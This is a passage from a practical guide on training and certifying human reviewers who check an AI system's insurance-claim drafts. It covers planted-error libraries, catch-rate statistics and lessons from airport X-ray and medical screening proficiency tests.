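High agreement does not guarantee good labels. Checkers who went over part of TRAIL changed between 5% and 6% of the steps they examined. But Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, later found that TRAIL's annotators had recorded the same malformed command sometimes under the tool that received it and sometimes under the model that wrote it. Two categories, "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance", also overlapped so much that the choice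 between them was arbitrary. When two labels overlap like this, a reviewer should not lose marks for choosing the other one.

Some claims have no single right answer, because competent experts read the same clause differently. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents 289 agent logs with each annotator's judgement and reasons. An insurer can likewise record each expert's judgement and reasons on contested claims and discuss these claims in training, but should keep them out of scored tests.

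### Grading difficulty and adding correct outputs

Severity is the harm an error would do, and difficulty is how often reviewers miss it. A payment with an extra zero is severe but may be easy to spot. The expert who writes an error is a poor judge of its difficulty, so the insurer should try each case on working reviewers and record how many catch the error. If 5 of 12 reviewers catch it, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 72%, so three bands (easy, medium and hard) are precise enough at first. The insurer can revise a case's band as more people see it.

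*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) shows how a library can include both errors of varying difficulty and correct outputs. The researchers prepared one clean copy and three altered copies of each of 30 recent scientific papers. Nearly every altered copy contained four errors, one each in the citations, mathematics, numbers and general content. Across a paper's three altered copies, each type appeared once as a subtle error, once as a clear one and once as a blatant one. AI reviewing tools generally caught more errors as severity increased. However, the researchers set the levels separately for each type, so a "subtle" mathematical error was not necessarily as hard to catch as a "subtle" citation error.

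The researchers used the clean copies to measure false alarms. Because real papers can contain mistakes of their own, the researchers checked whether each flag identified a real problem before counting it as a false alarm. An insurer's sound drafts need the same check. Some of these drafts should resemble flawed ones, such as a justified refusal for a slow leak. No reviewer should see both the sound and the altered version of a claim, because comparing them reveals the error.

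### A worked case: ratings of teaching videos

The July 2026 study by Dong and colleagues illustrates these steps. EduPanel, an AI system, had rated 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers altered 34 of the 120 ratings by at least two points, then threw out eight as invalid. They excluded cases where the experts had no clear consensus or where recognising the error required knowledge from outside the video. Of the 26 that remained, 17 were too harsh and nine too generous. At that rate, an insurer that wants 100 usable deliberate errors would need to write about 130.

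Twelve experts first rated the videos without help. They then saw EduPanel's ratings and reasons, recorded how far they agreed with each, and could change their own ratings. They knew that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its ratings. The 44% catch rate and 10% false-alarm rate used earlier to calculate d′ come from these 26 planted errors and 80 correct ratings. The experts caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, the largest the scale allows. An error's size is therefore a useful guide to how hard it is to catch, though experts missed nearly half of even the largest errors.

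Experts often doubted the AI's rating without changing their own. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's rating was a planted error, and 17% where it was correct. Keeping one's own rating can be a sensible response to bad advice. But a claims reviewer who doubts a faulty draft and still accepts it has let the error through. A test built from the library should therefore count an error as caught only when the reviewer flags the draft.

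The reference ratings are the study's main weakness. A single researcher settled them after reading the experts' ratings and discussion and the AI's comments, so they were not independent of the people or the system being tested. When the researchers repeated the analysis with four other sets of reference ratings, all based only on the experts' unaided scores, the experts' measured ability to separate planted errors from correct ratings hardly changed. That makes the reliance on one researcher less worrying, but the unaided scores agreed only moderately with each other (0.38 on the agreement scale), so they are not a firm standard either.

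The study was also small, and about a quarter of the scored ratings were wrong, compared with 1% of the insurer's drafts. Every scored error was artificial. The researchers left out six ratings that EduPanel had gotten wrong by more than a point, so the results do not show how well experts catch the system's natural errors.

### Keeping three sets apart

The insurer should divide its cases into a practice set, an examination set and a live-use set for planting in ordinary work. Trainers explain the answers to practice cases, so those cases can no longer test anyone who has seen them. All versions of a claim should go in the same set. If a sound draft is in the practice set and an altered version of it is in the examination, a candidate may simply remember the right answer. Each set should have a similar range of error types and difficulty, and the examination set has to be large enough for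 the precision that the pass mark requires.

Test cases can leak because people who have taken a test talk about it and files get copied. Litvak published all 100 planted errors and accepted that this ended their usefulness as a test, reasoning that others could easily repeat the exercise with new papers. An insurer should restrict access to its examination and live-use sets and log everyone who sees a case, including the trial reviewers. A sudden rise in the catch rate can reveal a leak. If 5 of 12 people caught an error in the trial and 19 of the next 20 catch it in the examination, the insurer should withdraw the case and find out why the rate rose.

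### Learning from published collections

Several research groups have published collections of failures by AI agents. An insurer can borrow error types and methods from these collections, but the cases make poor exam material because they are public and come from other systems.

TRAIL contains 148 traces with 841 errors. Labelling and checking took 110 to 120 minutes per trace, or roughly 270 to 300 hours in total. Even so, the collection has very few examples of many error types, because badly formatted output and failure to follow instructions make up 42% of the errors. An insurer that collects errors as they occur will have the same problem and will need to create examples of the rare types.

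To save time, Cemri and colleagues had an AI model label most of the 1,642 traces in the MAST collection. In a comparison with expert labels, the model found 77% of the failures the experts had marked. MAST's list of failure types is also incomplete, as its creators acknowledge. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures developers had reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and 63% of them belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST.

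No library contains examples of errors that nobody has noticed. *MASIF* (2026), a newer collection of 1,828 traces, gives an idea of how many there may be. An AI model labelled the traces, then two people independently audited 45 of them. They found 21 further failures, but only five of these were found by both. When two people search separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of the total:

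estimated total = (number the first person found × number the second person found) ÷ number both found

If each auditor found 13 of the 21 failures, both found the same 5, and the estimated total is 13 × 13 ÷ 5, or about 34, so both missed about 13. The true number may be higher, because the formula assumes that one person's misses are unrelated to the other's, and some failures are hard for everyone to find. An insurer can make the same calculation when two experts re-check the same accepted drafts. To find unfamiliar kinds of errors, it can also have experts decide some claims without seeing the AI's drafts, then investigate every difference between their decisions and the drafts.

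### Retiring cases after a model update

A library stays useful as long as the AI system keeps making the same kinds of error. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) argues that failures within one fixed system tend to fall into a limited number of recurring kinds. But *MAESTRO* (2026) found that different models running the same kinds of agent fail in characteristic ways. EduPanel overrated the visual qualities of videos by an average of 0.67 points when it ran on a Gemini model, but by only 0.06 on a GPT model. After a switch from the Gemini model to the GPT model, reviewers who had learned to expect generous visual ratings would be looking for a bias that had largely disappeared.

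Updates can also introduce new errors. The AI developer Anthropic warns, in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, that teams who wait for problems to appear in live use may find that fixing one failure creates others. No study has tested a rule for updating a library of this kind, but the insurer could start with this one:

1. Before switching to the new version, run every claim in the library through it five times, since its drafts may vary.
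2. Run a random sample of 1,000 past claims that have reference answers, and have experts examine every draft that differs from the reference answer.
3. Keep an error type in the examination and live-use sets if the new version still makes that error in either run.
4. Otherwise, retire the type from both sets, archive its cases and run them again at the next update in case the error returns.
5. Replace the retired cases with the new version's own errors, matched for difficulty where possible, and use made errors until there are enough natural ones.

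If the new version is wrong on 1% of claims, the second step should produce about ten errors, including some of a type the old version never made. The rule applies to types of error rather than individual claims because reviewers still need to recognise a misapplied exclusion, even if the new version correctly handles one claim that the old version got wrong.

Retiring a rare error type requires more caution. In the earlier example, the old version converted foreign currency in 30 drafts and got 20 wrong. If the new version gets all 30 claims right, its error rate on such claims could still plausibly be as high as 10%. The insurer can retire the type from the examination but should keep a few currency cases for practice.

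A change in the policy wording or the law can make a reference answer wrong even when the model stays the same. Experts should then re-check every case that depends on the changed clause before anyone uses the case again.

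## Running practice sessions with feedback on misses

In ordinary work, the claims reviewer sees about one seriously wrong draft every eight hours and rarely learns whether they caught it. A trainer with an error library can present four wrong drafts and four sound ones in an hour, give the right answer after each decision, and have about 20 minutes left to discuss mistakes.

### One session, step by step

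Suppose one of the eight is the kitchen-floor claim from the sample library record, in which the AI mistook a sudden leak for gradual wear and refused to pay.

1. The trainee reviews the file in the usual five minutes, then records a decision, the evidence for it and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. This trainee accepts the refusal with a confidence of 4 and writes "old floor, wear exclusion applies".
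2. The trainee sees the reference answer: the insurer should pay £3,950.
3. The trainee has two minutes to go back into the file and find the evidence that decides the claim. Only then does the trainer point to the surveyor's sentence about the failed pipe joint and to clause 4.2, which covers sudden leaks.
4. Together they name the cause of the miss, using the trainee's note and the computer's log of which documents were open.
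5. In a later session, the trainee gets a new claim with the same kind of error, such as a burst washing-machine hose that the AI has put down to poor maintenance. A justified refusal for a slow leak goes into the same session as a lookalike.

The written decision stops trainees from persuading themselves afterwards that they would have flagged the draft. The confidence rating helps explain the miss. A trainee who accepts the refusal with a confidence of 5 probably misunderstands the exclusion, while one who accepts it with a confidence of 2 had doubts and did not act on them. If a trainee flags a sound draft, the trainer should ask which evidence should have settled the doubt.

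The cause of a miss determines what the trainee should practise next.

| Cause | What happened with the kitchen-floor claim | What to practise |
|---|---|---|
| Not looked at | The trainee never opened the surveyor's report | The review procedure, on files where the deciding fact is in a different document each time |
| Looked at but not recognised | The trainee read about the joint but did not realise that clause 4.2 covers it | Matching surveyors' findings to policy clauses |
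| Recognised but excused | The trainee noticed the joint but assumed that the AI had a good reason to discount it | Writing down what would justify the draft, and flagging it if the file contains no such thing |

Research on visual inspection similarly separates searching from deciding. Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger tested a model of this division using data from 416 airport screeners. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, distinguish targets that people never look at from those they look at but don't identify. They cite eye-tracking studies in which radiologists had not looked at the area around the cancer in more than a third of their misses. In the rest, the radiologists had looked in the right place, so advice to search more thoroughly would not have been enough.

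A reviewer who can see the AI's reasons is at particular risk of recognising a problem but excusing it. Trainers cannot detect this from a log of opened documents, which is another reason to have trainees write down their evidence.

### What the dispute over deliberate practice means for reviewers

The case for this kind of practice goes back to a 1993 paper by Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, who studied violin students at an international music academy. The best violinists had spent more time than less accomplished students practising alone on exercises their teachers had designed. They reported having practised for an average of around 10,000 hours by early adulthood. The researchers concluded that the amount of practice could largely explain differences in eventual performance.

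In 2014, Macnamara and colleagues tested that conclusion in the meta-analysis of 88 studies that produced the 14% figure given earlier. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) breaks the corrected result down by field. Practice explained 24% of the variation in performance in games, 23% in music, 20% in sports, 5% in education and even less in the professions. Ericsson and Harwell object that the meta-analysis counted almost any structured activity meant to improve performance. That is a fair objection to the low figure for the professions, where few people have a teacher setting them exercises. But Hambrick and his colleagues point out that Ericsson had rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including several he had previously cited in support of his own view. Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated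 the violin study with a double-blind procedure and did not reproduce its core finding.

An employer can choose a training policy without settling this dispute. The percentages measure how much practice explains differences between people, while a trainer wants to know whether practice improves a particular person. Hambrick and colleagues accept that it can improve a person's performance enormously. In one early experiment, a college student went from remembering 7 random digits to 79 after more than 200 hours of training.

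Differences between people matter for certification. Among the chess players in one study that Hambrick and colleagues describe, reaching master level took between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice. If reviewers vary anything like as much, hours of training are a poor guide to competence, and an insurer should move trainees on when they perform well enough.

Output review meets some of the conditions for deliberate practice more easily than others. Trainers can easily give immediate feedback once they have reference answers, and they can set a clear goal by demonstrating a good review. Repeated attempts are harder to arrange, because a trainee who knows the answer to a claim cannot review it afresh and needs a new claim of the same kind.

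Deliberate practice requires a teacher who knows which exercises work, and this is the condition that output review meets least well. Trainers of output reviewers have almost no experience to draw on, whereas music teachers have centuries of it. The term "purposeful practice" therefore fits these sessions better. Ericsson and Harwell use it for individual practice that aims at improvement but lacks such a teacher.

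### Adaptive training of airport screeners

Airport security has tested this kind of practice on working staff. Screeners search X-ray images of bags for banned items, many of which they seldom or never see at work. X-Ray Tutor, a computer program, shows them images of bags with and without such items. A screener clicks on anything suspicious, decides whether the bag is safe and rates their confidence. The program then gives the right answer and makes any banned item flicker. As the screener improves, the program shows items at less familiar angles, hidden behind other objects and in more cluttered bags.

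At a mid-size European airport, 97 screeners used X-Ray Tutor for about 20 minutes a week over six months, while 112 colleagues used a conventional training program. Everyone took the same test at the start, after three months and after six months. The test showed 128 bags twice, once with a banned item and once without.

After three months, the X-Ray Tutor group's sensitivity (d′) was 1.04 standard deviations above the comparison group's, a large difference. The comparison group did not improve. At a second airport, 84 screeners using X-Ray Tutor gained a similar advantage over 79 who used a different conventional program, though that group also improved slightly. For security reasons, the researchers published no detection rates, so outsiders cannot tell how many more dangerous items the trained screeners would find.

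Half of the banned items in the test had also appeared in X-Ray Tutor, in different bags. The other half were new but similar in shape to trained items. At the first airport, the trained group improved by 1.19 standard deviations on the familiar items and by 0.92 on the new ones, so most of the gain carried over. The gain may not carry over to items that look very different. Other researchers have found that detection drops sharply when new images replace the ones people trained on. Similarly, a claims reviewer who has practised on sudden leaks may get better at checking claims about burst hoses but not at checking currency conversions.

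The gains also depended on the type of item. Screeners were initially much worse at finding homemade bombs than guns, but after six months of X-Ray Tutor they found both about equally well. They improved least at finding knives, which ended up as the hardest items to find, possibly because they are small and have few distinctive features. Practice may also help less with some claims errors, such as a missing sentence in a letter that otherwise reads well.

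*Computer-Based Training Increases Efficiency in X-Ray Image Interpretation by Aviation Security Screeners*, by Michel, de Ruiter and colleagues, also followed 97 screeners over two four-month periods of training. The screeners got faster at finding banned items. They also got more accurate, mainly by catching more items rather than by raising fewer false alarms. Some trained several times a week and others only a few times over several months, and the researchers attribute much of the difference in results to this. The study had no comparison group, so they could not rule out that the keenest screeners would have improved anyway.

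There is some evidence that the gains carry over to live work. *Adaptive computer-based training increases on the job performance of x-ray screeners* (Schwaninger, Hofer and Wetter, 2007) measured detection at work with a system that inserts images of banned items into the X-rays of real passengers' bags, and found that detection rose with training. This is a more demanding measure than a classroom test, although the inserted items were still artificial.

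These experiments have three weaknesses. The research group that developed X-Ray Tutor took part in them. The test had the same screen layout as X-Ray Tutor, which gave its users an advantage. The researchers took those users' training time from the program's records, but relied on security companies and authorities to report it for the comparison groups.

X-Ray Tutor also differed from its rivals in several ways. It adapted to each screener, had a far larger collection of items, showed them from many angles and placed them in new bags each time, so nobody can say which difference produced the gains. Variety may be the easiest to copy. For example, an insurer can put the same misapplied exclusion into a short file and a long one, with the deciding fact sometimes in the surveyor's report and sometimes in the plumber's invoice.

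A small practice set may be useful. Novices who learned to find tumours in chest X-rays did about equally well on new images whether they had gone through one set six times or a set twice as large three times. But claims are easier to remember than X-rays, so a trainee who sees a claim again may just recall the answer.

### PERFORMS and the readers of breast X-rays

Breast screening has the same shortage of errors to learn from. Readers in the United Kingdom's screening programme must read at least 5,000 women's mammograms (breast X-rays) a year. Screening finds seven or eight cancers per 1,000 women, so a reader who examines the minimum number sees only 35 to 40 cancers a year. PERFORMS, a national scheme, supplements these with sets of difficult cases. According to *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023), all readers in the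 country have to take part, and a new set of 60 cases is available twice a year.

The practice sets of mammograms contain far more cancers than ordinary screening does. RSNA's *AI Performs Comparably to Human Readers of Mammograms* (2023) describes two consecutive sets with a total of 70 cancerous breasts, so a reader can see about as many cancers in one set as in a year of work. Readers record their decisions, then immediately see how they compare with an expert panel's opinions. Once everyone has finished, readers also receive anonymous figures comparing them with their peers. If a reader scores far below the rest, the scheme alerts the reader and the regional quality office, which can arrange further training.

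PERFORMS scores correlate only weakly with readers' performance at work. Researchers compared the PERFORMS results of 452 readers in England with three years of their screening records. The correlation was 0.18 for cancer detection, 0.15 for the share of women recalled for further tests, and 0.26 for the share of recalled women who had cancer. Chen, James and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between missed breast cancers on mammography*, compared missed cancers among 536 readers and found a correlation of 0.23. This means that test results account for about 5% of the differences between readers in the cancers they miss at work, so the paper's conclusion that PERFORMS accurately reflects real performance is too generous.

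Part of the problem is that real screening results are a poor measure of a reader's skill. A reader who does the minimum of 4,500 first readings in three years would find about 35 cancers, and that number would typically vary by about six, or 17%, by chance alone. Readers' actual detection rates varied by about 20%. For readers near the minimum, most of the differences could be luck, which no test can predict. An insurer that checks its test against five errors a week will have the same problem.

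PERFORMS is more useful for finding the weakest readers. Of the 452 readers, 56 scored far below the others on at least one test set. In real screening, those 56 found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.9 for everyone else. In *Breast imaging readers’ performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme*, Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues (2025) found that 2.7% of readers in an international screening trial that used PERFORMS had extremely low cancer detection.

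An old objection to such schemes is that people read differently when they know that no patient depends on the answer. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had already judged in the clinic, mixed with new ones. They had performed better in the clinic and differed less from one another. But other readers have caught more cancers in a test than at work.

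The PERFORMS results suggest that readers flag more readily in a test than at work. RSNA reports that 552 readers averaged 90% sensitivity and 76% specificity, so they caught 90% of cancers and wrongly flagged 24% of the cases without cancer. These rates give a criterion (c) of −0.29, which indicates a lean towards flagging. In real screening, readers recall only about 5% of women. Difficult test cases explain some of the gap, but an insurer should not assume that a reviewer who flags freely in practice sessions will do so at work.

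None of this shows that taking part in PERFORMS makes readers better. The closest evidence is *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, which followed 41 readers around the year they first used test sets. The readers whose cancer detection improved most in practice tended to have caught more cancers in the test but also raised more false alarms. They may have been more willing to flag possible cancers rather than better at telling cancers from harmless shadows.

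Practice sets can also aim to reduce false alarms. In October 2021, PERFORMS offered an optional set designed to help readers recognise features that do not need recall. Chen, James and colleagues (2023) studied 317 readers who took a regular set before and after it, and found that their recall rate was significantly lower afterwards. That is an improvement only if the readers still found as many cancers. For the same reason, a claims trainer who uses a set of sound but suspicious-looking drafts should check the catch rate afterwards.

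### Which feedback to give

A trainer could give several kinds of feedback on the kitchen-floor claim.

| Feedback | What the trainee sees | What the trainee still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | The draft was wrong and should have been flagged | Why it was wrong |
| Explanation | Clause 4.2 covers sudden leaks, and this was one | Where the file says so |
| Location of the miss | The surveyor's sentence about the joint, highlighted | Why that sentence changes the decision |
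| Peer comparison | 5 of 12 colleagues caught this error | What to do differently |
| Viewing record | Which documents the trainee opened, and for how long | Whether they understood them |

X-Ray Tutor combines the right answer with the item's location and information about the item, and PERFORMS combines expert opinion with peer comparison, so research on them cannot show which part of the feedback helps most. When a trainee misses a claims error, it makes sense to give the answer, the location and the explanation together, since each supplies something the others lack. Peer comparison on a single claim mostly shows whether colleagues caught the same error. It is better kept for an occasional review of overall results, where it can reveal that a trainee misses far more wrongful refusals than colleagues do.

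Eye-movement feedback has mostly failed in tests. Peltier and Becker had 369 students search for a target that appeared in only 10% of the pictures. In the first three experiments, the target was Waldo in "Where's Waldo?" scenes, and some students could see which parts of the picture they had already covered.

In the first experiment, a grey veil lifted from each part of the scene as the student looked at it. These students found 75.5% of the targets, compared with 65.3% for students who searched normally. In the second, each part turned grey after the student had looked at it, and detection fell from 65.9% to 53.4%. In the third, the veil lifted automatically, section by section, without eye tracking, and detection fell from 71.0% to 59.1%. Neither form of eye-movement feedback made a difference in a fourth experiment, which used a simpler search for a letter T among Ls.

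Peltier and Becker suggest that the feedback in the second experiment discouraged second looks. Students who got the feedback went back to 13% of the areas they had viewed, compared with 30% for those who didn't. A crowded area may need more than one look. A claims screen that ticks off each document as the reviewer opens it could also discourage second looks. Forcing people to take longer doesn't help either, since penalties for answering too fast made people slower but no more accurate in earlier experiments that Peltier and Becker describe.

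The experiments gave all of this feedback during the search. They did not test whether it helps to show people afterwards which evidence they overlooked, so a trainer can still use the viewing record to work out the cause of a miss. Trainers could also show trainees how an expert searches, which improved both search and accuracy in earlier research cited in *Training focal lung pathology detection using an eye movement modeling example*. For claims, the equivalent would be a recording of an experienced reviewer working through a file and explaining what to open next.

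### Moving from error-rich practice to realistic error rates

Practising on drafts of which half are wrong teaches a trainee to recognise errors but also to expect them. Practising only at the real error rate is impractical, because at 1% the trainee would need four weeks of full-time work to see 20 errors. The insurer could instead use three stages, with targets that are untested starting points.

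| Stage | Drafts | Wrong drafts | Feedback | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | After each draft | Catches at least 16 errors and flags no more than 4 of 20 sound drafts |
| 2 | 100 | 20 | After every ten drafts | Catches at least 16 errors and flags no more than 8 of 80 sound drafts |
| 3 | 200 | 2 | At the end | Expected catch rate of at least 70%, calculated as below |

Trainees should know that errors become rarer with each stage, but not how many errors a stage contains. Anyone who falls short of a target repeats the stage with new drafts, concentrating on the most common reason they missed errors.

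Two errors are too few to measure a catch rate in the last stage, but the 198 sound drafts give a good estimate of the false-alarm rate. If the trainee's sensitivity has not changed since stage 2, rearranging the formula for d′ gives the catch rate to expect:

z(expected catch rate) = d′ + z(false-alarm rate)

Suppose a trainee catches 16 of 20 errors in stage 2 and flags 8 of 80 sound drafts. Their d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. In stage 3, they flag only 4 of the 198 sound drafts, or 2%, for which z is −2.05. Adding this to their d′ gives 0.07, which corresponds to a catch rate of about 53%. Even if the trainee caught both errors in stage 3, they would be on course to miss nearly half the errors at work.

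To reach an expected catch rate of 70%, this trainee would have to flag about 11 of the 198 sound drafts. With the stakes assumed earlier, at which a reviewer should lean neither way, the best number of sound drafts to flag is about 29. A trainee who flags fewer than 11 has become too reluctant to flag drafts, and one who flags many more than 29 is wasting colleagues' time.

The calculation is reliable only if both stages have a similar mix of sound drafts. If stage 2 has more lookalikes, which tend to cause false alarms, the false-alarm rate will fall in stage 3 even if the trainee is just as ready to flag. The estimate of d′ is also rough, because someone who catches 16 of 20 errors could have a true catch rate between 56% and 94%. A low result should therefore lead to a conversation and another attempt rather than a fail. If a trainee is too reluctant to flag, a short return to error-rich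 practice with feedback may help. In experiments, this made people flag more, but their false alarms also rose.

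## Setting the entry examination and its pass mark

Practice sessions show a trainer what each trainee needs to work on, but an entry examination must determine whether someone may review claims without anyone checking their work. A score of 16 errors found out of 20 is too imprecise for that decision.

### Testing the work itself

A multiple-choice paper can test whether candidates know the policy wording and the escalation rules. It is cheap to mark, and AI-audit credentials generally use this format. But it does not test the hard part of the job, which is finding the relevant facts in a surveyor's report. For example, a question about which finding would prove that a leak was sudden might list "a failed pipe joint" as an option, so candidates would only have to recognise the answer.

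Cervical screening has faced the same problem. Laboratory staff check Pap smears, which are slides of cells from the cervix, for abnormal cells. In the 1990s, three US institutions developed computer-based tests for these staff. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that regulates US laboratories, reported in *Medicare, Medicaid, and Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Program* (2009) that a federal advisory committee thought the tests could show whether people identified abnormal cells correctly. The committee also wanted a version that tested whether people could locate the cells. An insurer could use a short knowledge test to decide who is ready for the examination, but should certify people based on how well they review outputs.

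In the examination, candidates should review unseen drafts on the screen they will use at work, with the full claim file and the usual option to escalate. They should also note the evidence for each flag, so the examiner can recognise lucky guesses.

A realistic time limit is harder to set. In 1993, two consumer groups sued the US government because its test for people who read smears allowed 12 minutes per slide, while laboratories could have them read 100 slides in eight hours, or one every 4.8 minutes. The government replied that 100 was a maximum, that the test had more abnormal slides than ordinary work, and that the slides' staining and the answer forms might be unfamiliar. It eventually kept the 12 minutes. Drafts in an examination full of errors also take longer to check than ordinary ones, but a generous limit would pass reviewers who can find errors only when working at half speed.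 The insurer could allow an average of five minutes per draft, let candidates divide the time as they like, and try this limit on working reviewers first.

The examination needs sound drafts as well as wrong ones. A candidate who accepts every draft can still score well on accuracy, so instead of setting a total score, the insurer should require candidates to meet both a minimum catch rate and a maximum false-alarm rate.

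### The yearly test for people who read cervical smears

The United States has tested individual smear readers nationwide since 2005. Congress ordered the test in 1988 after *The Wall Street Journal* reported on laboratories that had missed cancers, but for years nobody could collect enough slides with agreed answers. It is a proficiency test, which periodically checks working staff on cases whose reference answers the tester knows. People who keep failing have to stop work, so the test raises the same questions as an entry examination.

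The test is taken by both cytotechnologists, who screen the slides and mark suspicious cells, and pathologists, the doctors who make the diagnosis. *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty*, in the online edition of the federal rules (eCFR), requires a score of at least 90% and sets out what happens to anyone who scores lower.

| Attempt | Test | Consequence of scoring below 90% |
|---|---|---|
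| First | 10 slides in 2 hours | A retest within 45 days |
| Second | 10 slides in 2 hours | Remedial training, and re-examination of every smear the person reads until they pass |
| Third | 20 slides in 4 hours | An immediate stop to reading smears, and at least 35 hours of formal education before another 20-slide test |

The correct answer for each slide is one of four categories, and every test includes at least one slide from each category. Three pathologists must agree on the answer, and a biopsy must confirm any abnormality. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cytology; gynecologic examinations* gives the points for the 10-slide test. Where two numbers appear below, the first is for pathologists and the second is for cytotechnologists.

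| Correct answer | Answers "unsatisfactory slide" | Answers "normal" | Answers "low-grade abnormality" | Answers "high-grade or cancer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfactory slide | 10 | 0 | 0 / 5 | 0 / 5 |
| Normal | 5 | 10 | 0 / 5 | 0 / 5 |
| Low-grade abnormality | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 / 10 |
| High-grade or cancer | 0 | −5 | 5 / 10 | 10 |

Anyone who calls even one high-grade slide normal fails automatically, because nine correct answers earn 90 points and the miss takes away five, leaving at most 85. A pathologist loses ten points for a false alarm on a normal slide, but a cytotechnologist loses only five, since a pathologist will look at whatever the cytotechnologist flags. Claims reviewers whose flags go to a claims handler are in much the same position as cytotechnologists.

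A total score can still reward people for flagging everything. The rules allow a test with one unsatisfactory slide, one normal slide and eight abnormal ones. A cytotechnologist who called all ten high-grade would score 90 and pass.

The total also doesn't show whether someone misses too much or flags too much. *Gynecologic cytology proficiency testing failures* (2011) analysed 37,029 first attempts at the version of the test run by the College of American Pathologists, a professional body. Of 614 failures by cytotechnologists, 465 were automatic failures for missing a high-grade slide. Among pathologists who screened slides without a cytotechnologist's help, false positives were the most common problem, occurring in 124 of 194 failures. Stricter scoring for pathologists explains some of this difference, but the two groups would still need different retraining.

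Most people pass. CMS's *Cytology GYN Proficiency Testing Statistics* gives these results for 2025.

| Group | Tested | Failed first test | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cytotechnologists | 3,939 | 118 | 97% |
| Pathologists working with a cytotechnologist | 4,413 | 143 | 97% |
| Pathologists working without one | 183 | 29 | 84% |
| Everyone | 8,535 | 290 | 97% |

### The profession's objections and the regulators' reply

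Professional bodies opposed the test from the start. In *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations* (2006), a consortium of six organisations argued that yearly testing was excessive because nothing suggested people lose the skill within a year, and recommended a test every five years. It also objected to testing people individually, since laboratory staff consult each other, and to deducting more points for a missed cancer than for a false alarm.

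The consortium's best-supported complaint was that a candidate could fail because of the slides they happened to get. In one workshop, 92% and 94% of participants gave the expected answer for two low-grade slides, but only 66.7% did for a third. The consortium wanted test providers to try out every slide on working staff and keep only those that people read consistently. One existing programme required at least 90% of participants to put a slide in the right broad category.

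CMS accepted several of these points in its 2009 proposal. It suggested 20 slides every two years, a trial of every slide, a written appeals procedure, and no automatic failure for one missed high-grade slide. It kept the 90% pass mark because few people failed the first test and even fewer failed the second. It also defended individual testing, which the law required, because inspections were still finding serious misdiagnoses and results from Maryland suggested that scoring whole laboratories would hide weak groups such as pathologists working alone. CMS's *Publication of Proposed Regulations for Gynecologic Cytology Proficiency Testing (PT)* (2009) reports that 33% of those pathologists failed their first test in 2005 and 11% in 2007.

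The proposal drew 690 submissions. *In mandated cytology PT, fatal flaws remain* (Lane, 2011) reports that most comments asked CMS to replace the test with continuing education. CMS answered that education alone would not satisfy the law. It withdrew the proposal in 2011 and kept the yearly 10-slide test, but made smaller changes through guidance, adding slide trials, feedback on wrong answers and disclosure of the appeals process.

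It remains uncertain whether the test protects patients. Crothers, Blond and Chmara (2014), in *Pap proficiency testing for whom when and why*, point out that more than 99% of people pass within three attempts and that there is no solid evidence that the test improves patient care. But they think it has discouraged pathologists from screening alone. CMS tested 434 such pathologists in 2007 and 183 in 2025, a fall of 58%, while the total number of people tested fell by 32%. The test may therefore have done more by persuading weak performers to give up the work than by failing them, though other changes in laboratories could explain the drop.

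Some evidence suggests that test scores reflect accuracy at work. In a study that CMS describes, researchers re-examined 500 slides that each of 85 screeners had already reported, and found that the screeners' accuracy at work correlated moderately with their test scores. The comparison was weak because the test had only ten slides and the researchers had not tried them out beforehand.

An insurer should be careful about copying the rule on trying out cases. If at least 90% of people read each slide correctly, the average candidate gets at least nine out of ten right, so a high pass rate is partly built in. Disagreement about a smear often means that the right answer is uncertain, but in a claim it may only mean that the evidence is hard to find. Only 5 of 12 trial reviewers caught the error in the kitchen-floor claim, but the surveyor's report and clause 4.2 prove it, so a case like that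 belongs in the examination.

### How many cases are enough

A test is meant to judge ability beyond the particular cases in it, as *Competency assessment and proficiency testing* (2000) notes, so luck in the choice of cases can affect who passes. The table shows the chance of passing for people with different true accuracy, assuming every case counts equally and the pass mark is 90%.

| True accuracy | 10 cases, pass at 9 | 20 cases, pass at 18 | 60 cases, pass at 54 |
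|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91% | 92% | 97% |
| 90% | 74% | 68% | 61% |
| 80% | 38% | 21% | 3% |

On a ten-case test with a 90% pass mark, someone who is right 90% of the time fails about 26% of the time, and someone who is right 80% of the time passes about 38% of the time. These are not the actual error rates of the US smear-reading test, which uses weighted scores. A longer test would fail the 80% candidate much more reliably, but it would not help the 90% candidate, whose ability is exactly at the pass mark.

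In 2006, George Nagy, a pathologist at the New York State Department of Health, argued to the federal Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee that tests should be longer. According to the committee's *Summary Report* (2006), he considered it worse to pass an incompetent person than to fail a competent one, because the competent person would probably pass the retest, while the incompetent one would keep reading patients' slides until the next test. He proposed a test of 40 to 60 slides when people enter the profession, then a test every five to ten years. Committee members worried about the logistics and recommended 20 slides every three years.

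For output reviewers, the number of known errors matters more than the total number of cases, because only the wrong drafts measure the catch rate. To estimate a catch rate of about 70% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the insurer needs:

number of errors = 1.96² × 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 0.10² = 80.7, or 81

With 20 errors, the margin is 20 points either way. At the real error rate of 1%, a candidate would need more than 16 weeks to see 81 errors, so the examination must have a much higher error rate.

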